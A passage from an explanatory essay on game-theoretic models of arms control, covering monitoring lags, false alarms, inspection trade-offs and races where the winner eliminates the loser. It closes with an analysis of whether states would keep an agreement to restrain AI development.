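This is only a partial answer to the renegotiation objection. In the model, the cheater can end the race at once by accepting the treaty that the injured state prefers, so in equilibrium it loses at most the difference between the old terms and the new ones. If the old treaty was already the one the cheater liked least, it risks nothing by cheating. But fairly small concessions may be enough to deter it. In the missile example, at a δ of 0.9, cheating is no longer worthwhile if the new terms reduce the cheater's payoff from 3 a year to 2.78 or less. The injured state would gladly insist on such terms, although Fearon found that lopsided agreements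 are harder to enforce because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat.

Fearon used the model to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union made so little progress on arms control in the 1950s. Both expected to face each other for a long time, so the standard theory predicts that they would have worked on verification and moved toward cooperation. Verification was an obstacle because the Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections as cover for spying, but Fearon thought that disagreement over terms mattered more. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output", and concluded that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for small concessions.

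Later agreements also fit the model. The 1963 test ban covered tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. By the time of the first strategic arms agreement in 1972, satellites could monitor missile deployments, and the main obstacle was disagreement over the numbers and types of weapons each side could keep. Fearon used this history to dispute the claim by Downs and colleagues that fear of cheating had kept arms agreements shallow. If that were true, leaders should have been unhappy about missing deeper cuts and eager to improve enforcement, but Downs and colleagues had not shown that they were.

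The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had interpreted the same decade as a game of Deadlock, in which most US officials preferred an unrestricted race to any agreement they could realistically get. Fearon replied that Eisenhower and Dulles regarded the race as costly but expected the Soviet Union to give in first. Evangelista accepted that both men saw the costs, but argued that the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not and could block concessions. Fearon pointed out that the Chiefs had no formal veto. The Dulles memo supports Fearon's view of Dulles, but one memo cannot show what the whole government would have accepted. The disagreement matters for reversion because the threat of a race cannot deter a government that prefers the race.

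Fearon acknowledged that allowing only two possible treaties is a strong restriction. If states can propose any compromise and know each other's preferences, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. When they are unsure of each other's preferences, long delays are possible but not inevitable.

Some statistical evidence supports the model's prediction that agreements expected to last longer take longer to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) examined a random sample of international agreements on different issues. Those without a fixed end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or that the parties otherwise expected to be short-lived. However, open-ended agreements may also take longer because they tend to cover harder problems. A fixed term may help rivals reach an arms agreement sooner, but a known final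 year can make the agreement harder to enforce.

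## What happens when cheating is detected late or by mistake?

The calculations so far assume that a rival detects every violation before the next round and never mistakes compliance for cheating. Real monitoring fails in both ways. Late detection gives the cheater longer to benefit, and a false alarm can send two governments that kept their word back into an arms race.

### Late detection

Suppose a government can cheat for k years before its rival responds. It gets T in each of those years and P in every year after that, which is worth

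T(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏP/(1 − δ).

Permanent restraint is still worth R/(1 − δ), so the threat of a race deters cheating if

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

This is the earlier threshold with δᵏ in place of δ. In the missile example, the right-hand side is 0.5. For a government with a δ of 0.9, δᵏ is 0.53 with a six-year lag and 0.48 with a seven-year lag, so restraint is still worthwhile at six years but not at seven.

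Fearon's 1998 model includes a similar condition, in which the lag is the time a state needs to detect cheating and respond to it. A state that detects a new missile immediately but takes four years to respond deters cheating no better than one that takes four years to detect the missile and then responds immediately. The condition depends on the lag multiplied by the discount rate, so a government that discounts the future at half the rate will comply under a lag twice as long.

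Fearon also pointed out that governments have no reason to negotiate seriously over limits they do not expect to be able to monitor. Serious talks will therefore mostly concern weapons that are fairly easy to monitor. Someone who studies only those talks may conclude that monitoring is a minor obstacle.

The formula assumes, in the agreement's favor, that the cheater's lead disappears as soon as the rival responds, so that both then get 1 a year. If several years of secret building left the cheater with 2 a year in the race, the longest tolerable lag would fall from six years to three. If the head start decided the race for good, returning to the race would not punish the cheater at all.

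### Uncertain detection

Often the delay has no fixed length, and each year of cheating simply carries some chance of discovery, q. A government that cheats for one year gains T − R. With probability q its rival finds out, and the cheater then loses R − P in every later year, which is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) when it cheats. Cheating does not pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, or

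q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)).

By the one-shot deviation principle, the same condition also rules out a plan to cheat every year until discovered. The condition assumes that the victim cannot infer the cheating from its own payoff, perhaps because hidden missiles do no harm until a crisis. In the missile example, where δ is 0.9, q must be at least 0.2/1.8, or about 11 percent.

This figure is surprisingly low, because at 11 percent a year discovery takes nine years on average, yet a known lag of only seven years is too long to deter cheating. The difference arises because the cheater discounts the future, so the chance of being caught in the first year or two matters a lot to it, while the chance of getting away with it for twenty years adds little. An uncertain discovery date therefore deters cheating better than a known date equal to its average, which is a reason to prefer irregular inspections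 to a fixed timetable.

The table applies both formulas to the missile example, with T = 5 and R = 3.

| δ | Race payoff (P) | Longest lag that still deters | Lowest yearly chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 13 years | 5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 4 years | 21% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 6 years | 11% |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 2 years | 44% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 year | 43% |

A government that is less averse to an arms race needs closer monitoring. If the formula gives a q above 100 percent, the government would cheat even under perfect monitoring, because it fails the punishment condition.

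Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, derived several "paradoxes of information", one of which is that the better a verification technology is, the less often states use it. The 11 percent threshold suggests one possible reason. If an inspection finds hidden missiles half the time, inspectors must visit in about 22 percent of years to meet the threshold, but if it always finds them, visits in about 11 percent of years are enough.

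### False alarms

Under grim trigger, a single mistaken report of cheating ends the agreement forever. If monitoring produces a false alarm in 5 percent of years, the agreement will more likely than not collapse within 14 years, even if neither side ever cheats.

The standard analysis of this problem concerns cartels. In Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), firms agree to hold down output to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not what the others produce. The price falls when demand is weak as well as when a firm overproduces, so the firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price drops below it, they all return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then resume the cartel.

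No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, so every firm can work out that a low price was due to weak demand. They start a price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, each would gain by overproducing and the cartel would collapse. In Friedman's version, where every firm can see what the others do, the punishment never occurs. Green and Porter argued that recurring price wars could be part of how a successful cartel works, whereas economists had often read them as signs of failed attempts to form one.

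The same reasoning applies to missiles. Suppose monitoring catches a violation half the time, both states see every alarm, and δ is 0.9. After an alarm, both states race for a set number of years and then return to the limit. The table gives the shortest race that deters cheating and each state's average yearly payoff (weighting later years less) when neither ever cheats.

| False alarms, per year of compliance | Shortest race that deters | Average payoff with that race | Average payoff with a permanent race |
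|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 5% | 4 years | 2.73 | 2.38 |
| 10% | 5 years | 2.46 | 2.05 |
| 15% | 8 years | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| 20% | None is long enough | – | – |

Without false alarms, threatening a permanent arms race does no harm, because the race never happens. With false alarms, governments that comply will sometimes be punished too, so they do best with the shortest race that still deters cheating. False alarms also make cheating harder to deter, because a state that may face a race even if it complies gets less from the agreement and so has less to lose by cheating. When the false-alarm rate is 20 percent, the agreement fails whatever the punishment.

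The two sides can reduce false alarms by ignoring small or ambiguous signs, just as a cartel can lower its trigger price, but they will then miss more real violations. They can also settle for looser limits, so that they need fewer and shorter arms races. Green and Porter noted that the best cartel similarly gives up some profit in normal periods so that it needs fewer and shorter price wars.

False alarms strengthen the case for renegotiation, because both governments in the table know that neither has cheated but are still supposed to race for four years. Green and Porter's firms could not punish only the cheater, as Farrell and Maskin proposed, because they could not tell who had cheated. States often can tell, but an innocent government would be even less willing than a guilty one to hold back while its rival built missiles.

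Arms control has more sources of error than a cartel does. In a 1985 article on arms races, Downs and colleagues listed imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation and control. A government may see a rival's new radar clearly but misjudge its purpose, or a military service may break a limit without its leaders' approval. Downs and Rocke's 1990 book belongs to a line of research that, according to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), took imperfect monitoring for granted and asked how best to design verification around it.

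In some settings, even the best strategies cannot avoid these needless punishments. Yared (2010), in *A dynamic theory of war and peace*, modeled an aggressive country that demands concessions from a weaker one, which is sometimes unable to make them. The aggressive country cannot tell inability from refusal. Rather than assuming a simple trigger strategy, Yared looked for the best equilibria, meaning those in which neither country could do better without the other doing worse. In all of them, peace is always followed by some chance of war.

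The punishment in Yared's model builds up gradually. After a missed payment the aggressive country asks for more next time, and after a successful one it asks for less. A long run of bad luck pushes the demands so high that only the threat of war can enforce them, and then war sometimes follows. The war can be temporary, but temporary wars can continue in the long run only if the countries are patient, war is very damaging and concessions are a small burden. Otherwise the two countries end up in permanent war. Yared's example is the First Barbary War of 1801–1805, which followed missed American tribute payments to the Barbary States of North Africa. The model is about tribute, but arms control poses the same difficulty, because if a state always forgave a failure that might be innocent, its rival would have no reason to comply.

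### Alarms that only one side sees

Every firm in Green and Porter's cartel sees the same price. Intelligence about weapons is usually secret, so a government may not know that its rival thinks it has cheated. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, separated three problems that discussions of conflict tend to run together:

- *Mistrust* is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities. State A may suspect that State B never valued the limit.
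- *Misperception* is imperfect observation of what a rival does. A may mistake B's space rocket for a missile.
- *Misunderstanding* is uncertainty about what a rival has observed or how far it trusts you. B may not know that A made the mistake.

In the main model, two rivals take turns moving first, and a peaceful move sometimes looks aggressive. Each rival is either a normal type, which prefers peace as long as the other is peaceful, or a bad type, which always acts aggressively. Neither knows the other's type.

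If both sides see every misperception, two normal rivals, A and B, eventually settle into peace. After a run of false alarms, B may turn hostile, but A understands why and keeps making peaceful moves until B sees one correctly.

If only B sees the signal of A's behavior, one early misperception can lock two peaceful rivals into conflict forever. B responds with hostility to what looks like aggression. A cannot tell that this was a response, so it becomes hostile too, and each side's fear then seems confirmed. This happens when misperceptions are rare, because a signal of aggression is then stronger evidence that the rival really is aggressive.

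In a further version, each side remembers only the last move. Conflicts then end after a while, because both sides realize that a conflict this long could have begun by accident. But making misperceptions rarer does not eliminate conflict, even in the limit, unless mistrust also falls, because fewer conflicts start but each one lasts longer.

These rivals differ from the states in the missile example. They care only about the current round, and a normal player never has a reason to cheat on a rival it trusts, because it prefers peace to exploiting a peaceful opponent. The model therefore shows how a false alarm spreads, not whether the threat of a race deters cheating. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky report a similar contrast for threats. In a model in which one side makes claims that the other sees imperfectly, patient players can keep the risk of conflict very low by using a tripwire, a fixed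 level of apparent aggression that triggers resistance. This works only if both sides see the signal. If only the defender sees it, it will be tempted to let violations pass, since nobody else can tell that it failed to respond. Deterrence then breaks down completely across a large class of strategies.

Rivals should therefore show each other their evidence, as the United States and the Soviet Union could in the commission they created in 1972 to handle complaints about compliance. But showing a rival a satellite photograph also reveals how good the satellite is, which may help the rival hide its next violation.

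### Inspections that would help an attacker

Better monitoring could reduce both late detection and false alarms, and inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race. States still often refuse inspections, and Coe and Vaynman attributed this to what else the inspectors could learn. A visit to confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also reveal how to attack the base.

In their model, State B may try to arm and State A watches. In each period A can offer B a settlement or take some costly action, such as war, sanctions or building arms of its own. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to start arming in secret. Suppose an attempt to arm costs c and succeeds within the period with probability λ, and A notices a failed attempt with probability τ. The two can make a deal that B will not secretly break if

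δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]V ≥ δλG − c.

V is the surplus the deal creates by avoiding arms and conflict, and G is how much better off B would be with its new weapons than under punishment. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most A can take away from B, weighted by the chance that A learns of the cheating, either by catching it early or by seeing the new weapons once they appear.

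The faster a state can arm, the more closely it must be monitored. Suppose that the alternative to a deal is war, that arming costs almost nothing, and that the new weapons would be worth three times what the war would destroy. If an attempt to arm has a 10 percent chance of success each period, A must notice about 22 percent of failed attempts. If the chance is 20 percent, A must notice half of them. Monitoring must also be closer when the weapons gained by cheating would matter more. Coe and Vaynman observed that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. Warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons, which are small and look like civilian technology.

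If A's own spies and satellites are good enough, the states can make a deal without inspections. If not, B must allow inspections, but A must not learn so much from them that it would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness would reassure A without endangering B. Coe and Vaynman called this the *transparency–security trade-off*.

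They also reached the stronger conclusion that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing of military value, however fast B could arm and however slowly A would respond. Under perfect monitoring, A would know at once that B had broken the deal, and the race would go as it would have gone without a deal. The deal would therefore leave A no more exposed, and would save both sides the cost of the race while it lasted. But this holds only if A can respond as quickly as it could have without the deal. If A had let its weapons factories close in the meantime, it would already be losing the race when it detected the cheating, even with perfect monitoring.

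The model assumes that A never mistakenly detects arming. Coe and Vaynman noted that a modest rate of false alarms would not change the basic results, but that a higher rate would make a deal harder to sustain. In their first case, however, a false alarm led to war. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996, but the United States invaded in 2003 largely to end them.

American intelligence agencies had reason to doubt that they would detect a hidden Iraqi weapons program. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War, and it hid most of its biological program for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Only intrusive inspections could have settled whether Iraq was still hiding weapons programs. Those inspections would have covered Saddam's palaces and the security office that both concealed the programs and protected him.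 At the time, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow the regime, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of guilt.

Coe and Vaynman concluded that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. The recordings are good evidence of why Iraq obstructed the inspectors. Their conclusion about what would have happened without the trade-off is less certain, because Iraq planned to resume its programs once sanctions ended and the US government wanted Saddam out of power.

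The agreements of the 1920s and 1930s fit the theory well. The great powers limited large warships without inspections. These ships took years to build, and spies could easily count them. The powers failed to limit armies and air forces, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to military use. Inspections could have helped, and the Allies had used them in Germany after the First World War. But Britain feared that inspectors would reveal its military weakness, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then stop trusting British promises to defend it.

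Two Cold War comparisons suggest that monitoring affects whether rivals can reach an agreement. Talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, while similar talks succeeded in 1972, once satellites could do the monitoring. Talks on intermediate-range missiles, which moved around on trucks, stalled in the early 1980s over an American proposal for inspections anywhere at any time. American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections at their own sites. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections and a sensor outside a Soviet missile factory that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of the others. These comparisons are more persuasive than a single failure would be because the rivals stayed the same while the monitoring changed, although Soviet politics also changed a great deal between 1983 and 1987.

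Coe and Vaynman describe arms control as exceedingly rare, and their main evidence is the scale of arming. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2 percent of its output, and most of that spending was outside any agreed limit. They estimate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of all military spending over the past two centuries. That figure shows how important the cases are, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Some of those governments may have armed because they preferred the race or could not agree on terms, in which case better inspections would not have changed their decision.

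## What changes when the winner of the race can eliminate the loser?

A state can punish cheating by returning to the race only if it survives the cheating. In the missile example, as in the other games that folk theorems cover, the state always survives, and both states face the same choices and payoffs the next year. This is not true if the winner of a race can conquer its rival, disarm it or shut it out of the competition for good. The stage game then stops repeating, and the loser can no longer hold the winner to the race payoff of 1.

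The order of gains and losses also changes. In the missile example, the cheater gains first and loses later, so a patient state complies. But a state that tries to eliminate its rival pays for the race first and benefits later, so patience can be a reason to cheat.

### A race that ends the rivalry

Suppose restraint pays each state 1 a year. If one of them cheats, both race for a year and get 0. The cheater then wins with probability p and gets W in every later year, while the loser gets 0 forever. Permanent restraint is worth 1/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth δpW/(1 − δ), so restraint holds if

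δpW ≤ 1.

If the winner takes over the loser's share, W is 2. When a head start gives the cheater a 60 percent chance of winning, a government will comply only if its δ is at most 0.83, so one with a δ of 0.7 will comply and one with 0.9 will cheat. With the original missile payoffs, both would comply.

The injured state would still carry out its threat to race, because otherwise it would certainly lose. But all the threat can do is lower p. Without a response, the cheater would win for sure. The response cuts its chance to 60 percent, and to deter a very patient cheater it would have to cut it to 1/W, or 50 percent. (A stalemate that pays the cheater nothing counts as a failure to win, so forces that can survive any attack help here.)

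A cheater with no head start would have a 50 percent chance of winning against an equal rival. Any head start raises that chance, so it will tempt a sufficiently patient state when the race only redistributes a fixed total. Two states of unequal strength have the same problem even without a head start, because the stronger one has a better than even chance in an open race. Very patient states will keep such an agreement only if racing does lasting damage to what they are competing for. If the winner gets 1.6 a year instead of 2, restraint holds at any δ as long as p is at most 0.625. A risk of catastrophe for both sides would have a similar effect.

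A longer race helps restraint a little because it delays the winnings. If the race lasts five years, the condition becomes δ⁵pW ≤ 1, and in the example restraint holds up to a δ of 0.96. But when pW exceeds 1, restraint still fails for governments with δ close enough to 1, whatever the fixed length of the race.

The two states still face a Prisoner's Dilemma, but now they play it only once. At a δ of 0.95, cheating is worth an average of 1.14 a year, mutual restraint 1, a race that both start together 0.95, and being cheated 0.76, which is the same order as T, R, P and S. Both states would be better off with the agreement than with a race, but they have no later rounds in which to punish cheating.

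### The future as a reason to fight

International relations scholars first approached this problem by debating what states want. Neoliberal institutionalists assumed that states care mainly about their own gains and expected a good deal of cooperation, while structural realists assumed that states care about gains relative to their rivals' and expected conflict. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that the difference need not lie in preferences. In Powell's model, states worry about relative gains or ignore them depending on the constraints they face. Similarly, neither state in the elimination example cares how well the other does, but each must worry about a rival's lead because the rival can use it to take everything permanently.

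Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated this approach. Grieco, a realist, called Powell's model constructive but objected that it left out other important reasons states are sensitive to relative gains.

Earlier that year, *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell 1993) had put the decision to attack into a model with an infinite horizon. In the model, two states repeatedly divide their resources between military power and the things they actually value, and decide whether to attack each other. Under certain conditions neither ever attacks, because each has enough weapons to make an attack unattractive.

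The outcome also depends on whether states arm in turn or at the same time. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, pointed out that Powell's states take turns, so each chooses its arms knowing that the other can respond before it can adjust them again. In their own model, both states arm at the same time and then decide whether to fight, and the victor takes over the loser's country. If war is extremely costly, peace lasts. If war costs very little, even evenly matched states fight at once to avoid the cost of future arming. Between these extremes, permanent peace is generally impossible. If two states always matched each other's arms and never fought, either could save money by arming slightly less without making an attack worthwhile for the other. Both therefore vary their arms unpredictably, and sooner or later one is well armed when the other is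 poorly armed, and it attacks.

Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, modeled conflict over time and found that waste increases with the weight the parties give to the future, the growth rate of resources, the parties' initial wealth and the effectiveness of conflict. In the simple example, growth makes future control more valuable without raising the cost of the race. If everything at stake grows by 3 percent a year, a government with a δ of 0.82 behaves as though its δ were 0.845, which takes it across the 0.83 threshold from complying to cheating.

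Garfinkel and Skaperdas pursued the same idea in 2000. According to Caro-Burnett and colleagues, the winner of a conflict can eliminate the loser in both papers, but the models cover only two periods. Powell used an infinite horizon but concentrated on Markov perfect equilibria, in which states respond to the current situation and ignore how they got there. Jackson and Morelli did the same. A state that plays this way will not resume racing to punish a past violation, so these models could not show whether the threat of a renewed race would have kept the peace.

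### When weapons accumulate

Fearon's 2011 paper, cited earlier for its criticism of repeated games, offers a model in which weapons last from year to year. Each year, two states decide whether to build one more unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack. An attacker with at least m times as many arms as the defender wins, eliminates the defender and takes over some of its income. A lower m makes attack easier.

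Suppose each state has an income of 100 a year, a unit of arms costs 50, and conquest would add 50 a year to the winner's income. If neither has any arms, a state that builds one unit can conquer the other that same year. It pays 50 once and gains 50 in every later year, which is worthwhile if δ is above 0.5. So 0.5 is the highest δ at which states would comply, whereas in the missile example it was the lowest.

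Both states therefore build until neither could win by secretly adding one more unit. Fearon showed that they reach this point at the smallest whole number of units above 1/(m − 1), where m is the ratio of the attacker's arms to the defender's that an attacker needs to win. If an attacker needs three times the defender's arms, each state stops at one unit. If it needs one and a half times, each stops at three, because four against three is too small an advantage. If it needs only a tenth more, each builds eleven.

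No agreement to stay below the stable level will hold if states are patient enough to want conquest. Fearon explained that Prisoner's Dilemma models assume the players are "always around to punish" a defector, whereas here the victim may be gone. Fearon considered only Markov perfect equilibria, but that restriction doesn't affect this result. A state that breaks out from below the stable level wins before its rival can respond, so no plan to punish it later can deter it.

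The model suggests how low a limit can safely be. Its "unit" is whatever a state can build before its rival reacts. If that is 100 missiles and an attacker needs one and a half times the defender's force, a limit must leave each side with more than 200 missiles. If better monitoring halves this possible breakout to 50, a little over 100 is enough. Monitoring helps in this model by making the breakout too small to win a war, whereas in the repeated game it helps by bringing the punishment forward. Fearon therefore suggested that arms control might have more to do with agreeing on monitoring, or with revealing which states want conquest, than with using threats to restrain a buildup.

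States that already have more arms than they need can also gain from negotiating. Suppose two states each have four units, which cost money to maintain, and a change in technology makes three on each side stable. Neither can safely cut to three alone if a rival with four would then attack, but they can make the cut together.

The states may not stop at the stable level either. If reaching it would be expensive enough, they prefer to fight at the outset, when each has an even chance of winning. The cost of maintaining weapons strengthens this preference, because a state that has eliminated its only rival no longer needs to pay for deterrence.

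In Fearon's simplest version, states are always better off when defense is stronger. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, agreed that a large defensive advantage is best, because states can then deter attack cheaply. But in their model, which also has two states choosing arms and deciding whether to attack, welfare first falls and then rises as offense gets stronger. A shift toward offense can therefore leave states better off overall, even if it makes restraint harder to enforce.

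Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, was less pessimistic about cooperation. In this model arms also give a state more influence over disputed issues, so rivals can gain by limiting military competition. But each must keep enough arms that the other prefers the agreement to attacking, a limit Fearon called the "war constraint". When a state spends more on deterrence, peace becomes less valuable to it and war relatively more attractive, so its rival needs more arms to deter it. The rival's extra spending then has the same effect in return. This can happen even if neither state is uncertain about the other's aims, although such uncertainty is the usual explanation for arms races between states that only want security.

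### Permanent elimination

Caro-Burnett and colleagues used assumptions much more favorable to reversion. Their states can base their choices on everything that has happened, and diplomats always find the best available equilibrium. Without elimination, patient states in this model can disarm completely, as the earlier contest over a resource worth 100 a year showed. They then added the possibility of elimination. In some years, both states learn before arming that the winner of a war that year will be able to pay a fixed cost, X, to eliminate the loser. A winner that does so collects the whole resource every year from then on and needs no arms.

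Suppose both states have disarmed, war destroys a fifth of that year's resource, and a chance to eliminate the rival arrives. A cheater builds a tiny arsenal and refuses to settle. Its unarmed rival cannot resist. The cheater gets 80 − X that year instead of 50, and 100 instead of 50 in every year after that. Disarmament therefore holds only if

X ≥ 30 + 50δ/(1 − δ).

At a δ of 0.9, elimination must cost at least 480, nearly five years of the entire resource, and at 0.99 it must cost at least 4,980. The punishment for cheating does not appear in the formula because a successful attack leaves nobody to carry it out.

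The states can deter attack by arming in the years when elimination is possible, because an attacker can't be sure of winning when both sides have weapons. Suppose δ is 0.9, elimination costs 300 and the chance to eliminate arises in 10 percent of years. If each state stays disarmed in ordinary years and builds about 22 points' worth of arms whenever the chance arises, neither will attack. But arming also makes peace less valuable, as in Fearon's 2018 model. If elimination costs less than about 217, no amount of arming prevents war.

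That threshold also rises without limit as states become more patient. The paper's impossibility result is that, for any fixed cost of elimination, sufficiently patient states cannot avoid war once they get the chance to eliminate each other. At a δ of 0.99, war is unavoidable unless elimination costs at least about 4,500.

The result depends on X being a one-time cost, which hardly matters to a patient state because it is spread over an endless future. The same is true of the destruction, which in this model affects only the year of the war. But if holding down the defeated country cost 50 a year, the winner would be left with 50 a year, the same as under the agreement, and even the most patient state would have no reason to attack. For an actual conquest, the cost of a long occupation or of permanent damage to the territory may therefore matter more than the cost of winning.

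Unavoidable war is also extremely wasteful. With a δ of 0.9 and an elimination cost of 100, each state spends 220 on arms in the year of the war, eleven times what it would spend if the winner could not eliminate the loser. The model puts no ceiling on military budgets, so the exact figure should not be taken too seriously. For very patient states, the average payoff falls to 25 a year, compared with 50 under disarmament. They do no better than in the endless arms race of the earlier contest, even though here they fight only once.

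Until one state has the opportunity to eliminate the other, the two can still cooperate. Both know that war is coming, but attacking early would not be decisive. The coming war does weaken their restraint, because it leaves them less time to punish each other for cheating. If war destroys nothing and eliminating the rival is worthwhile, disarmament in ordinary years requires δ times the yearly chance of avoiding the final war to be at least two thirds. With a 10 percent chance of that war each year, δ must be at least 0.74. If the yearly chance of war is above one third, complete disarmament is impossible at any δ.

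A long record of compliance is therefore weak evidence that an agreement will last. Two states in this model might stay disarmed for decades and then, with no change in their patience or intentions, fight a war of elimination in the first year that either could win one.

The assumption that both sides see the chance coming favors the agreement, because it gives the potential victim time to arm before the attack. If one state could secretly discover a way to eliminate the other, the other would not know to arm that year.

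### When the loser can recover

Defeated states often recover. Caro-Burnett and colleagues pointed to Napoleon's return from Elba, and to Iraq's decade of rebuilding after the 1991 Gulf War destroyed much of its military capacity. In the second version of their model, a defeated state has some chance each year of recovering and contesting the resource again, and it can then punish the earlier cheating.

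If the eliminated rival eventually recovers, the result reverses for very patient states. A state that values the distant future nearly as much as the present gains little from a limited period of total control. It cares more about the much longer period after the rival recovers, when the two will fight repeated wars. Sufficiently patient states can therefore disarm completely, no matter how few resources it takes to eliminate a rival.

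The table covers both versions of the model, again assuming that war destroys a fifth of the resource and that a chance to eliminate the rival arises in 10 percent of years. In the last column, a defeated state has a 5 percent chance of recovering each year, so recovery takes 20 years on average.

| δ | Lowest elimination cost at which disarmament holds, if elimination is permanent | The same, if the loser recovers after 20 years on average |
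|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 147 | 127 |
| 0.8 | 230 | 175 |
| 0.9 | 480 | 251 |
| 0.95 | 980 | 235 |
| 0.97 | 1,647 | 85 |
| 0.99 | 4,980 | 0 |

More patience always makes disarmament harder if elimination is permanent, but if elimination is temporary, more patience makes disarmament harder up to a point and then easier. A government with a discount factor δ of 0.9, for example, cares enough about the future to want 20 years of control, but not enough to be deterred by what comes after.

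Disarmament is harder to sustain the longer a defeated state takes to recover. If elimination means a loss of 100 and recovery takes 20 years on average, disarmament can hold when δ is about 0.97 or higher. If recovery takes 100 years on average, δ must be about 0.995, which corresponds to a discount rate of half a percent a year. Few governments plan that far ahead, so in practice a defeat lasting a century is close to a permanent one.

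Moderately patient states can cycle between disarmament and war. Suppose δ is 0.9, recovery takes 20 years on average, and elimination costs less than about 29. The two states stay disarmed for around ten years, until a chance to eliminate the rival arises. They then arm heavily and fight, and the winner has the resource to itself for about 20 years. When the loser recovers, both disarm and the cycle repeats. Each stage is part of the best equilibrium these states can reach, so the return to war does not mean diplomacy has failed.

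If the elimination cost is somewhat higher, between about 29 and 251, the states can avoid these wars by arming whenever the chance to eliminate a rival arises. A rival's buildup may then be a way to keep the peace or a preparation for war. In the model, the two differ greatly in size. With an elimination cost of 100, about 19 points of arms on each side are enough to keep the peace, while states that expected to fight would each build about 150. Real governments would find it harder to tell which they were facing, because they see a buildup while it is under way and do not know where it will stop.

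Caro-Burnett and colleagues also found that states may choose war when they could have avoided it. If deterring an attack requires very high spending, both may do better by cooperating in ordinary years and fighting when the chance comes. Each then accepts an even chance of defeat in exchange for spending less on arms before the war and nothing after it while the loser is out of action. This seems the least realistic part of the model, because it assumes a government is neutral about gambling on its own survival. A government that feared elimination more than it valued total control would spend more to keep the peace, and the cost thresholds in the table would be too high for it.

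## Does an AI race with a winner-take-all prize pay the cheater less than restraint?

Many people expect that the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain a lasting advantage over every other state. If they are right, an agreement to hold AI back would have the same weakness as one between states that can eliminate each other, because a cheater who won would never be punished. But an AI race could also end in catastrophe for both sides, for example if they lose control of the systems they build. That danger could deter a cheater even where the threat of a renewed race would not.

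### The race as a single lottery

Aarne and Petrie (2025) reduced the question to one inequality in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose building verification devices into AI chips, and in an appendix they analyze when two rival powers would keep an agreement that relies on these devices. Either side can keep to the rules or break them secretly, perhaps by training a forbidden model in a hidden data center. Once the other side detects this, it drops the rules too, and both race without limits.

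They set the value of restraint at 1. The cheater wins the race with probability p, winning is worth W, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability d. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Cheating is therefore worth W(1 − d)p, and restraint is stable if

W(1 − d)p < 1.

In their example W is 1.5 and d is 0.1, so cheating doesn't pay if p, the cheater's chance of winning, is below 0.74. A government would have to think its odds of winning were about three to one before it cheated. Aarne and Petrie thought fast detection would make such odds unlikely, because p stays near 0.5 when the rival can respond quickly. But if W is 2, the threshold falls to 0.56, and even a small head start is enough to make cheating pay.

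Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 for W as a compromise. If governments cared only about keeping what they have, W would be near 1. If they valued territory and resources in proportion to the amount, it would be between 2 and 10, depending on how much they expected to hold under the agreement. The figure for d has slightly more evidence behind it. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more. Aarne and Petrie used 10 percent because they reasoned that an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous than the future in general and could also lead to a great-power war.

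The table gives the limit on p for other values. If the limit is below 0.5, a state does better by cheating than by restraint even when it has no head start over an equal rival.

| Value of winning (W) | Limit on p if d = 0.05 | Limit on p if d = 0.1 | Limit on p if d = 0.3 | Value of d above which no head start makes cheating pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.84 | 0.89 | None | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
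| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

The last column is 1 − 1/W, which follows from setting p to 1. The appendix gives this threshold as 1/W, apparently by mistake. The two agree only when W is 2, and the printed version is too high for smaller prizes and too low for larger ones. If W is 4 and d is 0.3, the printed version implies that no head start makes cheating worthwhile, but by the inequality a 36 percent chance of winning is enough.

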